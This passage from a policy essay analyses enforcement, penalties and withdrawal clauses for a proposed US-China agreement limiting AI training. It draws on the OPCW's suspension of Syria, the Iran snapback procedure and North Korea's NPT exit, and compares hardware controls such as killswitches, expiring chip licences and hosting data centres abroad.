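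The OPCW had few penalties available against Syria. It cannot expel a member, and a referral to the Security Council would have met a Russian or Chinese veto, according to Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights*. In July 2020 the executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and production sites, but Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, as DW reported. Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the council or hold office in the organisation. This was the first suspension in the OPCW's history, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021).

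The suspension had no fixed end date. It lasted until the director-general reported that Syria had completed the measures the council had requested, according to OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). Syria's allies therefore could not end the suspension by blocking a renewal, as Russia had done with the inquiry.

Losing these rights apparently did little to change the Syrian government's conduct. Cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. OPCW inspectors began a series of visits in February 2025 to examine sites, take samples and interview witnesses. On 9 July 2026 the executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus, in a decision with 67 co-sponsors, according to TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria’s rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*. The penalty may have helped mainly by giving the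 new government a clear list of things to do.

An AI agreement could separate finding facts from deciding on punishment, as the OPCW did when its staff named the attackers and governments then voted on the consequences. The two-member draft lets the United States and China veto the technical body's "decisions" but does not make clear whether these include factual findings. If they do, either government could suppress a report that it had trained a forbidden model. Drafters should let the technical body send its findings, with secrets removed, to all parties without needing approval.

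When Russia blocked action in the Security Council, the OPCW's members could still turn to their Conference of the States Parties. The two-member draft has no second forum that could act if its council deadlocked.

### Consequences that need no new vote

In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions stayed in force, but the UN lost its monitors. That October, eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team. It can publish evidence, but it lacks the UN's standing, and Russia and China can dismiss it as a group of their opponents.

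The 2015 Iran deal handled the veto more cleverly. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the UN's sanctions on Iran but included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring them.

1. A state that took part in the deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted.
3. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically.

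Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution in the second step. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, because Iran needed the resolution to pass.

Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it expired. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

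The United States had also tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after it left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that a state outside the deal could not use the procedure, and most governments ignored the American claim that the sanctions were back in force. Drafters who copy snapback should therefore specify who may trigger it, and whether a state keeps that right after it stops meeting its own obligations.

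Even the successful snapback restored only part of the old system. Russia and China regard it as invalid and say that the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The snapback revived a committee and an expert panel, but the panel's members were never approved. Russia and China rejected eight candidates in April 2026, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The committee had no chair and could not work. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel, although eleven Security Council members voted for it. France said it would look for other ways to enforce the sanctions, and one possibility was a monitoring team outside the UN like the one for North Korea, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026).

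Snapback stopped states from vetoing the penalty, but they could still block the appointment of the people who were to monitor it. The United States exploited a similar gap when it blocked the appointment of appeal judges at the WTO. An AI agreement should name the monitors in advance, or let the director-general appoint them, and should set aside money for their work before any dispute begins.

With those provisions, the reverse consensus rule suggested earlier for inspection requests could also apply to some penalties, even in a council of two. If the technical body reported that a site had exceeded the training ceiling, extra inspectors could go there after five days unless the United States and China both rejected the step.

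Automatic penalties work best when the council can easily reverse them. Extra monitoring can end as soon as the accused state clears itself, but destroying chips cannot be undone. For hardware, the first automatic step could therefore be to switch the chips off and seal them, with surrender or destruction only after a longer review. The technical body would have to start the process, because a government with that power could shut down a rival's data centres by making accusations.

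### The right to leave

Article XV lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". This wording is standard in arms control, and only the withdrawing state decides whether its interests are in jeopardy. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 so that it could build defences against missiles from smaller states.

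The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has such a clause, which requires three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, with a statement of the extraordinary events. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, during the dispute over special inspections, and suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, weeks after expelling the IAEA's inspectors, North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

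The other parties never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council took no action at the time. It imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. Scher and colleagues cite those sanctions as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop the nuclear programme.

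North Korea also kept the reactor, the spent fuel and the expertise it had built up as a party. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige a departing state to give such things back. The two-member draft tries to close this gap. A withdrawing party must give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and must use the year to show that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. It must also give up or disable its chipmaking equipment, along with the chip clusters noted earlier.

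At the same rate per chip as before, a state with a million H100s could perform $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling, in about 12 days. Removing 99% of the chips would lengthen the run to just over three years.

Given the North Korean case, the draft should also have addressed two smaller gaps. It does not require a departing state to explain its reasons, which would leave the other states with less to negotiate over. It also does not specify what happens to the twelve-month notice period if a state suspends its notice. Drafters should add that a new notice starts a new twelve-month period.

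Making exit expensive can also backfire. Suppose that leaving openly costs a state $L$, mostly in lost chips, while staying and cheating costs $L + X$ if others discover it, which happens with probability $p$. A government that counts only these costs will prefer to cheat when

$$p(L + X) < L$$

If a state loses no more by getting caught than by leaving, so that $X$ is zero, its expected loss from cheating is smaller than its loss from leaving unless detection is certain. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty for cheating has to be at least twice the loss from leaving to remove that advantage. A state that obeys the exit clause is certain to lose its chips, but the draft sets no minimum penalty for cheating, and the United States and China could each veto any penalty the council proposed against them.

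By late 2026 Iran was also considering withdrawal. Members of its parliament had drafted bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and were ready to pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Because it was under attack, Iran had little reason to fear the penalties for leaving, and if it left, the IAEA would lose its main legal claim to inspect the missing uranium.

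### When one of two members leaves

The draft does not specify whether a council member loses its vote when it gives notice of withdrawal. If members keep their vote, China could announce its departure and then spend twelve months vetoing the technical body's plans for removing Chinese chips and refusing to approve any place to send them. The European Union's treaty excludes a departing member from the Union's decisions about its departure. An AI agreement needs the same rule, and it must also put the technical body in charge of removing the chips so that the remaining member does not decide alone.

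When the year is over, the United States would be the council's only member. With no one else needed for consensus, it could appoint the director-general, order inspections and rewrite the agreement by itself. States that had joined an arrangement run jointly by two rivals would now be in one run by only one of them. They would have a strong reason to leave as well, particularly if they were friendly with China.

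From the same moment, no training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP could lawfully begin anywhere until the United States amended the text, because there would be no Chinese inspector to approve it. The United States would also have to pay the whole regular budget.

If one superpower withdrew, the agreement probably would not last long. Scher and colleagues worry that if one country leaves to race toward superintelligence, others may follow, and the remaining superpower would feel that pressure first. The INF Treaty also had more than two parties, but it did not survive the United States' withdrawal.

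A fallback council would give the other parties a reason to stay. Under the founding text, if either founder left, the remaining parties could elect four or five members to sit with the other founder, and the new council would choose a replacement for the missing inspector. The fifteen-member draft has less need for a fallback, because the fourteen remaining members could still meet its quorum. Neither arrangement could force the departed superpower to stop training, but either would keep the chip register, the inspectors and the export controls working. That would make it easier for the superpower to return and would stop a third state from using the confusion to build its own system.

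### Chips that a departing state cannot use

The draft relies on the departing state to hand over or disable its own chips, and threatens force if it builds dangerous AI afterwards. Scher and colleagues call this a minimal approach and mention several stronger ones.

| | How it works | What happens if the departing state refuses to cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removal during the notice period** | The state ships out its chips or makes them inoperable | Nothing, unless others use sanctions or force | Depends on the state that is leaving |
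| **Mutual killswitches** | The United States and China can each permanently shut off the other's clusters | The other country switches them off | A hacker or an unrelated crisis could trigger them |
| **Shared licences** | New chips run only while several parties keep approving them | The chips stop when the licence runs out | Existing chips have no locks, and owners may break new ones |
| **Data centres in third countries** | A host state can seize or destroy the chips | The host has to act | The host may give in to pressure |

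Killswitches would work fastest, but they would give each government a way to cripple the other's economy in minutes. In a crisis over Taiwan, each would have a reason to use them first. Neither military seems likely to connect its own computers to such a system.

Licences are safer because nobody has to attack anything. The chips stop working unless the parties renew their permission, which reverses the usual advantage of a state that blocks decisions, much as snapback did. The draft already lets the council deactivate chips remotely when it cannot verify how they are being used, but this takes consensus, so a council member could block the deactivation of its own chips. It could not stop a licence from expiring in the same way.

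With a million H100s, a state that left just after renewing a 30-day licence could still perform about $2.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP before its chips stopped. A one-day licence would cut this to less than $10^{26}$, but that is still far above the ceiling, and a brief fault in the licensing system could then switch off hospitals' and banks' AI services. Licences would therefore have to be combined with limits on how chips connect to each other, so that a data centre could not begin a large training run on the day its government left.

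They would also take time to introduce. Chips that can resist tampering by a capable government are probably years away, and the millions of chips already in use have no locks. Most AI chips last only a few years, so replacements would gradually bring most of the stock under licence if states did not hoard old ones. The draft lets the council cap annual chip production to prevent stockpiling before a withdrawal, but both members must agree to this too.

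Putting data centres in third countries needs no new technology. It might suit commercial services, which can tolerate a short network delay, but the United States and China would give a much weaker state control over computers that their companies depend on. A host such as Singapore or the United Arab Emirates would need considerable courage to seize the computers. Moving even a tenth of each country's chips abroad would take years of construction, and the rest would stay at home.

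Who approves licences matters as much as the technology. If every approving party must consent, any of them can cut off the others over an unrelated trade dispute. If any three of five parties could renew a licence, no single government could switch off another's chips, and a departing state could not keep its own running with the help of only one ally. A council of two cannot have both protections, because a departing state could license its own chips if one approval were enough, and either government could shut down the other's chips if both approvals were required.
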